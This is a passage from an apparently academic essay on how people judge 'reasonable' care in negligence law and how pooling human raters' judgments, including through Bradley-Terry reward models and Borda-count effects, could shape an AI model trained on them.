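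Some of the classifications are hard to believe. "Prudent" is classed as descriptive, alongside "dry" and "loud", although calling someone prudent is normally a compliment. "Unreasonable" is value-associated in 79 percent of its uses, which would make it a hybrid word on Baumgartner and Kneer's scheme, while "reasonable" is prescriptive. They suggest that positive and negative adjectives may work differently. The program classified 91 percent of test comments correctly, but Baumgartner and Kneer had divided the comments at random, so the test contained the same adjectives as the training set. The program's inputs also included the tone of the neighboring adjective and the difference in tone between the two, which together give the dictionary score of the word being classified. Some of its success may therefore have come from having seen the same words in training, and it may do worse on new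 ones such as "reasonable".

Even if the percentages are right, they count against the hybrid view only if one accepts Baumgartner and Kneer's reading of that view. Philosophers call a word like "brave" thick because it both describes someone as facing danger and praises them for it. Tobia could say that "reasonable" is also thick, and that part of what it describes is conformity with common practice. Baumgartner and Kneer concede that they measured the word's tone and not its descriptive content, which might even match that of "average". The 17 percent therefore doesn't measure how often people have common practice in mind, since someone can approve of a shop's schedule because other shops keep to it.

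### The person that raters imagine

Raters may also compare the defendant with themselves. According to Wu and colleagues, *The Reasonably Prudent Person, or Me?* (Simpson and colleagues, 2020) found that people often base their judgments of reasonableness on standards drawn from their own behavior. This could help explain Tobia's results. If most people believe they are better than average but short of ideal, a rater who only asks "What would I do?" will name an amount between the average and the ideal without weighing the two against each other.

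If raters judged conduct by what they themselves would do, the result would also depend on who the raters are. Store managers who check their own aisles once an hour would teach a model that hourly checks are enough. Customers who have never run a shop might base their answers on a guess about how often they would check, and that guess could easily be wrong.

Wu and colleagues studied which of a defendant's features people keep when they imagine a reasonable person in the same situation. They wrote 11 stories and listed 15 features of each defendant (background facts, traits and actions). In one story, Nadia, a 34-year-old software engineer with red hair, shoots her husband with his revolver while he is attacking her. He has already been to jail for abusing her. For each feature, 150 people rated how normal it was, how much control the defendant had over it and how relevant it was to the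 outcome. Another 200 people were in four groups. One group said which features a reasonable person would share, another said which a reasonable person would not have, a third said which they would change to undo the outcome, and the fourth said how far they agreed with standards such as "a reasonable woman".

People kept 59 percent of the features and changed only 6 percent, nearly all of them actions. They tended to keep normal features and change abnormal ones that the defendant could control. Bear and Knobe found that people mix the average and the ideal when they judge what is normal, so these choices don't show which of the two people had in mind. Many features were neither kept nor changed, which suggests to Wu and colleagues that people imagine only as much of the reasonable person as they need.

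People would largely undo the harm by changing the same features that they thought a reasonable person would not have. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.84. A rater who considered only what would have prevented the accident would therefore often agree with one who considered what a reasonable person would have done, even though negligence law treats causation and breach as separate questions. One difference was that control over a feature helped predict what a reasonable person would do differently, but not what people would change to undo the harm.

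Kneer had earlier found that judgments of reasonableness depend strongly on how things turn out, and he argued that this is probably not a bias. If he is right, hiding the outcome from raters would remove hindsight but also change the concept they apply. Their ratings would then fit the legal test better but be further from the ordinary meaning of "reasonable".

People disagreed most about which personal characteristics to include in the standard. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave a generic reasonable person an average of 68, standards based on background facts 55, and standards based on traits 52. Many ratings of the last two were near 0 or 100, so people disagreed more strongly than the averages suggest. Wu and colleagues have not yet worked out whether people were split over the same features or broadly accepted some and rejected others. If they were split over the same features, two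 raters could read the same vignette about Nadia and compare her with different people.

### How far the findings conflict

Most of these findings could be true of the same person. A customer might call a 15-minute schedule reasonable as praise, and think so partly because other shops keep to it. If asked for a number, the same customer might name one between the usual gap and the best possible one. Baumgartner and Kneer would detect the praise, Jaeger the influence of other shops, and Tobia the number in between.

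Jaeger's result about costs doesn't contradict Tobia's result about ideals either, because an ideal amount of care need not match the result of a cost-benefit calculation. Jaeger cites studies by the economist Kip Viscusi in which people making hypothetical business decisions consistently chose precautions that cost more than they were worth. People with such ideals would ignore the price of a hay dryer but still judge by what they thought a farm ought to do.

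The findings on how much common practice matters are harder to reconcile. It had a large effect on Jaeger's mock jurors, but added little to the ideal when Tobia asked about legal quantities without jury instructions. Jaeger's participants saw an exact percentage, which real jurors rarely do, and this may have made them think more about common practice than they otherwise would have. He replies that they also saw exact costs and ignored them. That shows they were selective about the information they used, but it doesn't show how much they would have thought about common practice if nobody had mentioned it. People rating vignettes may therefore give common practice more weight when the vignettes include figures on it.

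None of this evidence supports a strict statistical view of how people judge. Tobia's participants did not equate the reasonable amount with the average, and many of Jaeger's participants blamed defendants for not taking precautions that hardly anyone would have taken. The evidence cannot show whether people share one hybrid concept, use different concepts for different kinds of case, or differ from one another in the concepts they use.

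### One word in the instructions

The wording of American jury instructions varies by state. Baumgartner and Kneer note that California, Illinois, Florida and Pennsylvania refer to a "reasonably careful person", New York to "a person of ordinary prudence", and Texas to "ordinary care". Lawyers treat these as versions of one standard, but in the Reddit comments "ordinary", unlike "careful", is overwhelmingly descriptive. Jaeger acknowledges that the references to ordinariness in his own instruction may have steered participants toward common practice, and he proposes testing other wordings.

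In the earlier example, shops check their milk aisles every 30 minutes on average and the ideal is every 10. One developer might ask raters whether a shop took ordinary care, while another asks whether it was as careful as it should have been. If the first question leads raters to put a weight of 0.60 on common practice and the second a weight of 0.26 (the weights for product returns and trial delays), the reasonable gap between checks is 22 minutes for the first developer and about 15 for the second. A shop that checks every 20 minutes would then pass the first test and fail the second, even if both developers used the same raters and aggregation rule.

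Tobia's third experiment is some evidence that instructions can have effects of this size. Adding the jury instructions raised the weight for product returns from 0.08 to 0.60 and cut the reasonable share of profits for safety features from 32 to 18 percent. The two sets of answers came from different people, so part of the change may be chance. The jury instructions also increased the influence of the average on the 13 legal quantities but slightly reduced it on the 20 everyday ones, so a developer could not simply adjust for the instructions afterwards.

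Other words would probably shift the answers in other directions. Research by Igor Grossmann and colleagues, which Baumgartner and Kneer summarize, suggests that people associate "rational" with self-interest and "reasonable" with consideration for others. A shopkeeper who skips floor checks because lawsuits are rare might be rational in that sense but not reasonable.

Raters may, however, pay little attention to the wording. Jaeger cites a mock-jury study in which fewer than 40 percent of participants could identify the correct definition of negligence after hearing the instructions. He made his own participants answer a question about the definition before they could begin, and kept the definition on the screen. If raters skip the instructions and rely on their own idea of carelessness, changing a word will have little effect on their judgments.

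A developer can test whether the wording of the instructions affects judgments by randomly assigning raters different versions for the same vignettes. If the answers hardly differ, the wording matters little for those cases. If raters excuse shops when the instructions use "ordinary" but condemn them when the instructions use "careful", more ratings will not show which wording is right, and the developer will have to choose one on legal grounds before training the model.

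## How far judgments differ between experts and laypeople, countries and groups

Raters who read the same instructions still disagree. Some of this disagreement may be noise around a shared standard, as when a tired rater misreads a vignette or picks 5 when she would have picked 6 the day before. Raters may also hold different standards, in which case each would give much the same answer a week later. Or they may share a standard but disagree about the facts. Someone who has worked in a supermarket and knows how often milk gets spilled might think 40 minutes between floor checks is far too long, while a rater who believes spills are rare might think it reasonable. Both would still want more checks in a shop with more spills.

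A single set of verdicts cannot separate these explanations, because each rater usually judges a case only once. Comparing groups helps, because if noise were the only cause of disagreement, large samples of lawyers and laypeople, or of Germans and Lithuanians, would give almost the same average answers.

### The same questions in ten countries

Tobia ran his 2018 experiments on average, ideal and reasonable amounts with Americans, and he and his colleagues repeated them with 2,351 people in Brazil, Colombia, Germany, India, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United States. These countries have different legal traditions. Italian, Spanish and Colombian law, for instance, took their model of care from the "good father of the family", a figure from Roman law.

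The questions, translated where necessary, covered the 20 everyday and 13 legal quantities from the earlier experiments. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to estimate the average, ideal or legally reasonable amounts, aiming for about 70 people per group in each country. Participants estimating reasonable amounts first read the jury instructions about Mike and his open can of paint. Everyone typed in a number, so no scale could suggest an answer. The researchers excluded 75 people who did not enter the number 15 when asked to.

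For each quantity in each country, the researchers took each group's median answer and checked whether the legally reasonable median fell between the other two or equaled one of them. The article reports no regression like the one in the 2018 paper, so this count is its evidence. If three different medians came in random order, the reasonable one would be in the middle a third of the time. In nine of the ten countries, it met the researchers' test far more often, from 85 percent of the quantities in Brazil to 100 percent in Lithuania, with 94 percent in the United States.

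Counting ties as successes makes the pattern look stronger than it is. American participants gave 24 hours as the average, ideal and reasonable notice from a landlord, and this counted in favor of the hybrid view although it fits every view equally well. Tobia and colleagues also report a stricter count, which requires the reasonable median to lie strictly between the average and ideal medians. On that count, Lithuania falls from 100 percent to 48.5 percent (16 of 33 quantities), which is still more than a third. Every other country except India stays above half.

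In India the reasonable median was intermediate for only 30 percent of the quantities, and for none of them on the stricter count. Indian participants may understand reasonableness differently, but some of their other answers suggest a problem with the data. They put the ideal percentage of schoolchildren who are bullied above the average percentage, which happened in no other country. Careless answers or a poor translation could explain this. But the researchers noticed these oddities in the same data that failed to show the pattern, so a new Indian sample would be better evidence than these explanations.

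Tobia and colleagues conclude that reasonableness has a shared "conceptual core". In their view, people in most of these countries consider both what is typical and what is good when judging what is reasonable, and legal systems develop different standards from this ordinary concept. They contrast this with what they regard as the conventional wisdom, that "reasonable" is a usefully vague word whose many legal uses have nothing in common.

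The evidence supports a fairly weak version of this claim. The study had no comparison word, and people might also place a "moderate" or "acceptable" number of sugary drinks between the average and the ideal. Bear and Knobe had already found that people place a "normal" amount there. Later research by Bear, Knobe and others suggests that even the first number to come to mind reflects both what people think is likely and what they think is good. The countries may therefore share a general habit of thinking about amounts, and Tobia and colleagues accept that other words may express the same blend of average and ideal. They also did not test how far conduct must fall short of the reasonable amount before people call it unreasonable, which a jury has to decide.

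### Similar reasoning, different amounts

People in two countries can combine the average and the ideal in the same way and still give very different amounts as reasonable, because their estimates of the average and the ideal differ. The table gives medians for four quantities on which Tobia and colleagues found large differences between two countries. The last column uses those medians to calculate the weight on common practice with the earlier formula, w = (R − I) / (A − I).

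| Quantity and country | Average | Legally reasonable | Ideal | Weight on common practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of exercise a week: Colombia | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0.50 |
| Hours of exercise a week: Netherlands | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Loud events a year near a quiet neighborhood: Italy | 30 | 20 | 12 | 0.44 |
| Loud events a year near a quiet neighborhood: United States | 12 | 10 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial: Germany | 20 | 6 | 4 | 0.13 |
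| Weeks before a criminal trial: Lithuania | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Hours of notice before a landlord enters: Germany | 36 | 48 | 55 | 0.37 |
| Hours of notice before a landlord enters: United States | 24 | 24 | 24 | undefined |

Colombian and Dutch participants both put the reasonable amount of exercise halfway between the average and the ideal, though their answers differed by two hours. For loud events, the midpoint is 21 in Italy and 9 in the United States, which is also close to participants' answers of 20 and 10. The same formula would therefore work in both countries if it used each country's own averages and ideals.

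An equal blend fails for German trials, where it predicts a reasonable delay of 12 weeks and participants said 6. Some of the difference in weights between the two countries may arise only because the numbers are small, since moving Lithuania's reasonable median from 4 weeks to 3 would cut its weight from 0.50 to zero. Even so, the reasonable amount can be intermediate in both countries without people there weighing custom equally. A model that had learned only this shared pattern could predict only that a reasonable delay in Germany lies somewhere between 4 weeks and 20, which would not help a judge much.

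Tobia and colleagues picked out such cases because the countries diverged, so the gaps are larger than usual. They also warn against reading the gaps as differences in national attitudes, because they recruited people in different ways. The Lithuanian participants were recruited by word of mouth and were on average under 20 years old, while the Dutch came from a survey panel and averaged 46. In Lithuania, the median answer for a reasonable amount of unexpected costs in a $10,000 building contract was $20,000, probably because the translation did not make the size of the contract clear. Comparisons within a country are safer, since everyone there read the same translation and was recruited the same way. A company that hires raters in several countries could likewise mistake a difference in age or wording for a difference in standards.

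### Lawyers and laypeople

In Poland, the researchers recruited 53 legal experts and 218 laypeople. The experts' median estimate of the reasonable amount was intermediate for 85 percent of the quantities, compared with 97 percent for the laypeople. This difference of four questions out of 33 could easily be due to chance, because only about 18 experts estimated each kind of amount.

The two groups did differ on what a charity pays its lawyers. The laypeople put the average at $73 an hour, the ideal at $25 and the reasonable fee at $40. The experts answered $90, $50 and $50. The experts may have estimated a higher average because lawyers presumably know better what lawyers charge. But their ideal was also twice as high, and lawyers have an interest in that question as well as expertise.

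A small pilot study by Jaeger found a much sharper contrast. Before his experiments with mock jurors, he gave the cases from the first experiment to a class of Vanderbilt University students taking a joint degree in law and economics. Nearly all of them decided purely by whether the precaution was worth its cost, which very few of the laypeople did.

The students' judgments matched the Hand formula far better than the laypeople's did. However, most of the law professors in Martínez and Tobia's survey opposed using efficiency to judge reasonableness. The students had learned a particular theory of negligence and applied it, so their agreement with one another is evidence of good teaching but not that the theory is true. Jaeger concludes only that people can think about reasonableness in economic terms, even if most don't do so on their own.

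Judges also use the word "reasonable" differently from laypeople. Tobia and colleagues describe a study in which Julian Nyarko and Sarath Sanga compared the words used most similarly to "reasonable" in ordinary and legal texts. In ordinary texts these included "valid", "prudent" and "sensible", and in legal texts "rational", "justifiable" and "realistic". Nyarko and Sanga suggest that laypeople tend to use the word for ideal conduct, while judges also apply it to conduct that is merely typical. If so, legal training can have opposite effects, since it made Jaeger's students ignore common practice, while judges seem to allow for it more than laypeople do.

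Scholars disagree about whether legal training gives people a separate set of concepts. Joshua Knobe and Scott Shapiro argue that lawyers use the same criteria as everyone else when they decide whether an act was the legal cause of a harm. Tobia and colleagues cite Tobia's *Legal Concepts and Legal Expertise* (2024) among research that points to important differences between legal and ordinary concepts. Experts and laypeople can also share a concept and still give different answers. The judges in Solan and colleagues' study were less likely than laypeople to blame pollution for the workers' illness, but for some of them the reason may have been that they knew how courts had ruled on similar policies.

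A fairer test of expert judgment would measure an error under the legal standard itself, such as hindsight bias. Tobia and colleagues cite an experiment in which Susan and Gary LaBine asked mock jurors about a therapist who had assessed how dangerous a patient was. The therapist was found negligent by 24 percent of jurors when the patient later became violent, 9 percent when the vignette gave no outcome, and 6 percent when it reported no violence. If lawyers' verdicts varied less across the three versions, the lawyers would be judging better by the law's own standard, whatever theory of care they held.

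Without a test of this kind, whether experts judge better depends on one's view of reasonableness. On a strict statistical view, the community's judgments are the standard, so experts who depart from them are wrong by definition, unless they know facts that others don't. On the prescriptive view, a trained minority may be right and everyone else mistaken, but someone has to defend the theory they were trained in.

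### Men, women and harassment

American courts have debated whether to judge sexual harassment claims from the standpoint of a reasonable person or a reasonable woman. The case for the second standpoint rests partly on the assumption of a "wide divergence" between men's and women's perceptions. Earlier reviews had found little support for that assumption, so *The reasonable woman standard* (Blumenthal, 1998) tested it by combining the results of many studies.

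Researchers usually express such gaps as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary around their average. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Gender Differences in Perceptions of Sexual Harassment* (Rotundo, Nguyen and Sackett, 2001) combined 62 studies and found that women were more likely than men to regard behavior as harassment, with a d of 0.30. *An Updated Examination of Gender Differences in Sexual Harassment Perception* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) combined 72 results covering 27,767 people and found a d of 0.33.

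This gap is reliable but small. If judgments follow a bell curve, a d of 0.33 means that the average woman is more inclined to see harassment than about 63 percent of men. In a pool with equal numbers of men and women, gender would account for less than 3 percent of the variation. Two women chosen at random will usually differ by much more than the average woman and the average man do.

Zhou and colleagues also reused the questionnaires from two older studies. Both men and women were more likely than before to regard behavior as harassment, but the gap between them had not changed. A model trained on the older ratings would therefore be out of date for both sexes, even if the old rater pool had included equal numbers of men and women.

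### The police chase in Scott v. Harris

Groups may differ more when a case involves the police. In 2001, officers near Atlanta caught Victor Harris driving 73 miles per hour in a 55 zone. He refused to stop, and after a chase of about nine miles Officer Timothy Scott deliberately rammed his car. The crash left Harris paralyzed, and he sued Scott for using unreasonable force. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the US Supreme Court ended the case without a trial. Eight of the nine justices thought a police video of the chase discredited Harris's account so completely that no reasonable jury could have believed it. The Court put the video on its website and invited the public to watch it.

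In *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009) showed the car chase video from *Scott v. Harris* to about 1,350 American adults from an online survey panel. Participants first read a list of facts that both sides accepted, including that Scott knew the ramming could kill Harris. They then watched about six minutes of video and answered five questions about the danger, who was at fault and whether the ramming was justified.

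Most respondents agreed with the Court. About 75 percent thought the danger Harris posed justified the ramming, and 74 percent thought he was more at fault than the police. They were more divided over the chase itself, which 45 percent said was not worth the risk to the public.

The table shows how strongly different groups agreed that the ramming was justified, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The last column divides each gap by the standard deviation of all answers, which is about 1.6 when calculated from the published percentages.

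| Groups compared | Mean ratings | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 3.51 and 4.55 | 0.63 |
| Liberal and conservative | 4.01 and 4.80 | 0.48 |
| Egalitarian and hierarchical values | 4.14 and 4.73 | 0.36 |
| College degree and no more than high school | 4.10 and 4.61 | 0.31 |
| Women and men | 4.37 and 4.52 | 0.09 |
| Nonurban and urban | 4.44 and 4.48 | 0.02 |

The gap between Black and white participants is about twice the gap between men and women in the harassment studies. Even so, participants' traits predicted their answers poorly. Kahan and colleagues combined race, sex, age, income, education, region, family status, politics and cultural values in one statistical model for each question. On their measure of fit, these traits together accounted for 11 percent of the variation in answers about the ramming, and for between 4 and 14 percent across the five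 questions. The rest was variation between people with similar traits. Some of that was surely noise, because each participant answered each question only once, but the study cannot show how much.

People who combine several of the relevant traits do differ sharply. Kahan and colleagues used the model to predict how imaginary jurors would answer. Ron, a rich and very conservative white businessman from Arizona, would have about an 87 percent chance of agreeing that the ramming was justified, compared with about 36 percent for Linda, a liberal Black woman from Pennsylvania with a modest salary. The model can predict such a wide difference and still explain so little overall because few Americans closely resemble either of them.

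Kahan and colleagues describe this result as "constrained dissensus", meaning that a large majority held one view and the dissenters had much in common. They do not treat it as a forecast of a jury's verdict. Real jurors would also hear other evidence and the lawyers' arguments, and would deliberate, which might change some minds.

### Different experiences or different values

Kahan and colleagues explain the pattern mainly by values. They argue that people tend to perceive facts in ways that protect their standing in their groups, so someone who prizes respect for authority sees a dangerous fugitive, while someone who distrusts authority sees reckless police. *How Do People Come to Judge What Is "Reasonable"?* (Spruill and Lewis, 2023) puts more weight on information. Spruill and Lewis propose that people's social circumstances expose them to different information, which shapes what they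 expect to be reasonable before they hear about a case and how they revise that expectation as they learn more.

A developer could give all raters the same facts. This should bring their answers closer together if they disagree because they know different things, but it may not if they interpret facts to suit their values. Participants in the video study all read the same facts and watched the same chase, and they still divided by race and politics. But that result could also fit Spruill and Lewis's explanation, because six minutes of video cannot replace years of good or bad encounters with the police.

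Older and younger participants in the survey rated the danger to the public almost the same, at 4.84 on the six-point scale for those over 53 and 4.89 for those aged 18 to 36. This gives little support to a suggestion by Justice Stevens, who was 87 and the only dissenter in *Scott v. Harris*, that his colleagues would have been less alarmed by the video if they had learned to drive when fast driving mostly took place on two-lane roads. Older participants were, however, more likely to say that the chase was not worth the risk.

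Legal language may also affect groups differently. In excessive-force cases, American courts ask what an "objectively reasonable" officer would have done. Spruill and Lewis (2021) set out to test whether Black and white Americans start with different views of police officers, and whether that phrase shifts one group's views more than the other's. In survey experiments with nearly 2,000 people eligible for jury service, they found that legal language affects how people judge officers. If the effect differs between groups, a developer who changes the instructions could widen or narrow the gap between the groups' judgments, even with the same raters.

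### What pooling could average away

Pooling averages out random differences between raters. On the question about the ramming, the average of 100 randomly chosen raters would typically miss the population's average by about 0.16 points, and the average of 1,000 raters by about 0.05. This holds whether the differences are slips or firm personal standards. If personal standards are scattered around a common center, the average of a large pool will be close to that center, but that doesn't make the people far from it mistaken.

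A gap between groups persists as the pool grows, so the average rating depends on the share of raters from each group. If Black and white raters had the same average views as their counterparts in Kahan's study, the mean rating would be about 4.5 if 6 percent of the raters were Black, and about 4.0 if half were. Both means fall on the "justified" side, so in this case the mix would change the strength of the collective answer without reversing it.

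When opinion is more evenly divided, even a small gap between men and women can decide the outcome. If 45 percent of men would call some behavior harassment, a d of 0.33 implies that about 58 percent of women would. In a pool with equal numbers of men and women, about 52 percent would call it harassment, but in a pool with two men for every woman, only about 49 percent would. Hiring more raters in the same proportions would only make each pool's result more certain.

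Pooling also does not remove a bias that all the raters share, such as hindsight bias. A thousand graduates of the same law and economics course would reproduce what the course taught them, though a developer could detect this by recruiting people with other training.

When raters disagree because they know different things, it is better to give them the missing facts before collecting verdicts than to average the verdicts afterwards. In the supermarket example, that would mean telling everyone how often milk gets spilled. Any differences that remain are more likely to be differences in standards, and averaging those can produce an answer that suits nobody. Italians thought 20 loud events a year reasonable and Americans thought 10. The midpoint, 15, is fewer than the Italians thought reasonable and more than the Americans thought even the average field holds.

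## What averaging does to divided judgments

The midpoint between the Italian and American answers suited neither country. An average can also miss everyone's view within a single pool of raters. Suppose a handrail on a shop's stairs comes loose at nine in the morning, and 100 raters say how many hours the shop may take to repair it. Half say 2, because customers will lean on the rail all day. The other half say 24, because the shop has to find a carpenter. The mean is 13 hours, which gives the shop until ten at night. That satisfies neither group, because a repair that evening comes too late for the day's customers and still makes the shop pay for an urgent visit.

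The median is no better here. The 50th and 51st answers are 2 and 24, and the median is by convention their midpoint, which is again 13. If one rater switches from 24 to 2, the median falls to 2. No one in this pool holds a middle opinion, and a developer who reports a single number hides that.

### Mean, median and majority

The choice of rule matters in a different way when some raters' answers fall between two extremes. Suppose 40 raters say 2 hours, 25 say 4 hours and 35 say 24 hours, and each prefers times closer to their own answer.

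| Rule | Hours allowed | Raters who would prefer 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 2 | 60 |
| Median | 4 | (same answer) |
| Mean | 10.2 | 65 |

No other time can beat the median of 4 hours in a head-to-head vote. At least half the raters said 4 hours or less, and for all of them 4 is closer to what they wanted than any longer time. The same reasoning works for shorter times. The economist Duncan Black published this argument in 1948.

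Majority votes on each possible time set the same limit as the median, as they did for the intervals between floor checks. 40 raters would call 4 hours too long, and 65 would call 5 hours too long. A developer can therefore recover the median from yes-or-no verdicts alone.

The median is also hard to move by accident or on purpose. If a rater types 2,400 instead of 24, the mean jumps from 10.2 hours to about 34, while the median stays at 4. A rater who wants a longer limit can raise the mean by answering 48 instead of 24, but this doesn't change the median. Developers may choose between the mean and the median without noticing, because a model trained to minimize squared error on the raters' numbers will learn the mean, while one trained to minimize absolute error will learn the median.

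Black's argument fails if raters don't consistently like repair times less the further they are from their preferred time. Someone might most want the carpenter to come the next morning (24 hours), accept an immediate repair (2 hours) as second best, and like a hurried evening job (13 hours) least. Suppose a third of the raters hold that view, another third rank the times 2, 13, 24, and the rest rank them 13, 24, 2. Two-thirds then prefer 2 hours to 13, two-thirds prefer 13 to 24, and two-thirds prefer 24 to 2, so every repair time loses to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* attributes the discovery of such cycles to Condorcet, whose jury theorem gives the more hopeful view of majorities.

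### Judgments that depend on each other

A verdict of negligence rests on several findings, and pooling raters' judgments on each finding separately can produce a set of answers that no rater could consistently hold. Under a simplified rule, a shop is negligent exactly when the risk was foreseeable and a precaution was affordable. Suppose three raters apply this rule to the loose handrail.

| | Risk foreseeable? | Precaution affordable? | Shop negligent? |
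|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater B | Yes | No | No |
| Rater C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Rater B thinks the shop should have seen the danger but could not afford to guard the stairs. Rater C thinks it could have afforded a guard but had no reason to expect the rail to fail. Each rater is consistent, but the majority accepts both grounds for condemning the shop and then clears it. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, traces this doctrinal paradox to the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who in 1986 described three judges deciding a contract case. List also mentions a similar example from 1921. A model could predict the majority's answer to all three questions perfectly and still give inconsistent answers.

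The paradox can also arise without such carefully chosen raters. Suppose 60 percent of a large pool accept each finding, and opinions on the two are unrelated. Then only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent, accept both and condemn the shop, even though a majority accepts each finding. With two unrelated findings, this conflict occurs whenever between 50 and about 71 percent of raters accept each one. With the four elements of negligence, again assuming they are unrelated, the range is 50 to about 84 percent. Conflicts are probably rarer among real raters, because someone who is angry with the shop will tend to find against it on every point.

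If raters are consistent and contradictions only ever involve two judgments, majority voting cannot produce a contradiction. Suppose one majority said that 40 minutes without a floor check was too long, and another said that 60 minutes in the same shop was not. Any two majorities share at least one rater, and that rater would have contradicted himself. List explains that majorities can contradict each other once three or more judgments are inconsistent together even though any smaller selection of them is consistent. In the handrail table, A and B find the risk foreseeable, A and C find the precaution affordable, and B and C clear the shop. Any two of these majorities share a rater, but no rater belongs to all three, so none has contradicted himself.

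Changing the aggregation rule does not remove the difficulty. In 2002 List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved that no rule can meet four conditions at once when raters judge two separate propositions and a third that combines them. The rule must work for every combination of consistent opinions. Its results must be consistent and answer every question. It must count all raters equally. It must apply the same test to each proposition, using only the raters' opinions about that proposition.

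The handrail table proves this for three raters. Two raters accept "foreseeable", two accept "affordable" and two accept "not negligent". The rule applies the same test to each proposition, based only on how many raters accept it, so it must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Rejecting them is too, because it would mean that the risk was unforeseeable, the precaution was unaffordable and the shop was negligent.

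A developer therefore has to give up one of the conditions. One option is to pool the findings and deduce the verdict from them, which makes the shop negligent. Another is to pool only the verdicts and leave the findings undecided, which clears the shop. A jury uses this second method when it returns a general verdict.

Pooling the findings is better than pooling the verdicts if the findings are matters of fact. Suppose the risk really was foreseeable and the precaution affordable, and each rater has a 60 percent chance of being right about each. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a large pool will almost certainly get both findings right, although only 36 percent of its members will reach the right verdict. The case for pooling findings is weaker if raters take "affordable" to mean "worth the money" and disagree about how much safety is worth. The verdict deduced from the pooled findings could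 then go against a shop that 64 percent of raters would clear, even though no rater made a mistake.

Another possibility is to raise the threshold. A rule that accepts a proposition only when more than two-thirds of raters do can never accept all three inconsistent propositions, because some rater would have to accept them all. Nine votes out of twelve, the number that California requires from civil juries, would prevent inconsistency among two findings and a verdict, but not among four findings and a verdict, where the threshold has to exceed four-fifths. However, the two-thirds rule reaches no conclusion about anything in the handrail table, and like the unanimity rule in Miller's theorem, it would leave most questions unanswered when the pool is divided.

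### Comparisons and the Borda count

When developers collect comparisons, each rater reports only which of two answers is better, so the developers never see a 13-hour average or a contradictory table. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what a reward model learns from such reports when the data omit something that influenced the raters. This missing information, which the paper calls hidden context, can be the rater's identity, the instructions the rater received, or a passing mood.

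They proved that a model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers.

Suppose a shopkeeper asks how often to check the milk aisle. Answer X is "every 15 minutes", Y is "every hour" and Z is "every two hours". Of the raters, 51 percent rank the answers X, Y, Z, while 49 percent think frequent checks waste money and rank them Y, Z, X. If the developer shows only X and Y, X wins by 51 to 49. With Z included, X still beats each of the other answers by 51 to 49, so its Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, is 51 percent. Y gets 49 percent against X and 100 percent against Z, for an average of 74.5 percent. Adding Z gives Y the highest score, even though no rater changed their mind and every rater thinks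 Z is worse than Y.

In the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model, Y scores about 0.71 higher than X, and X scores about 0.80 higher than Z. The table compares the model's predictions with the raters' preferences.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 51% | 33% |
| X or Z | 51% | 69% |
| Y or Z | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, but each answer's predicted average is right. X, for example, wins 51 percent of its comparisons on average in both columns. The theorem holds because these averages match. If the model predicted too low an average for an answer, raising that answer's score would improve the fit, so at the best fit every predicted average equals the real one. An answer with a higher score also has a higher predicted average, and therefore a higher Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*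 (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the matching of averages back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked on it before Bradley and Terry.

The split does not have to be this close. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people, three of whom rank blue first, red second and green third. The other two rank red first, green second and blue third. Red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6, although a majority ranked blue first.

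Y's advantage in this example comes entirely from comparisons with Z, so it depends on whether the developer happened to include Z. That weakens the argument that Y is the more reasonable answer because nearly half the raters think X is the worst of the three and nobody thinks that of Y. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favors broadly acceptable answers over those with a narrow majority behind them, though critics complain that it rewards blandness. Broad acceptability is a plausible goal for a standard of reasonable care.

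Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for answers that appear at unequal rates, and in their version Y overtakes X once Z makes up more than 2 percent of the answers the developer draws for comparison. Z could even be a clumsier wording of Y that all the raters liked slightly less. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to generate many near-copies of the same answer, so the number of copies can affect the scores even when it doesn't reflect what raters want. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues showed that reweighting the comparisons can correct for this.

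Cleaning the data can also change the winner. Many developers replace the raters' choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. X wins both of its votes, so it now ranks first, even though the raters and the three answers are the same. Treating the minority labels as noise would therefore change the advice from an hour to 15 minutes.

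Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that the Borda count gives raters a reason to lie. Suppose the raters who favor X all claimed to prefer checks every two hours to checks every hour, even though they think the two-hour advice is careless. Y would then win fewer comparisons with Z, and X would have the highest Borda count.

### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should learn a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, the model gives every answer a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

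P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. In another version, the model assigns a probability to each of several score levels. A wide distribution suggests that people judge the answer differently for reasons the data do not contain.

They tested both versions on real human comparisons released by Anthropic. In half of these, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. They combined the halves without labeling them for the model, then measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers and how much from hidden context. With the mean-and-deviation version, the answers' share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone. It fell to 0.53 for the mixture, which showed that the raters had used different criteria.

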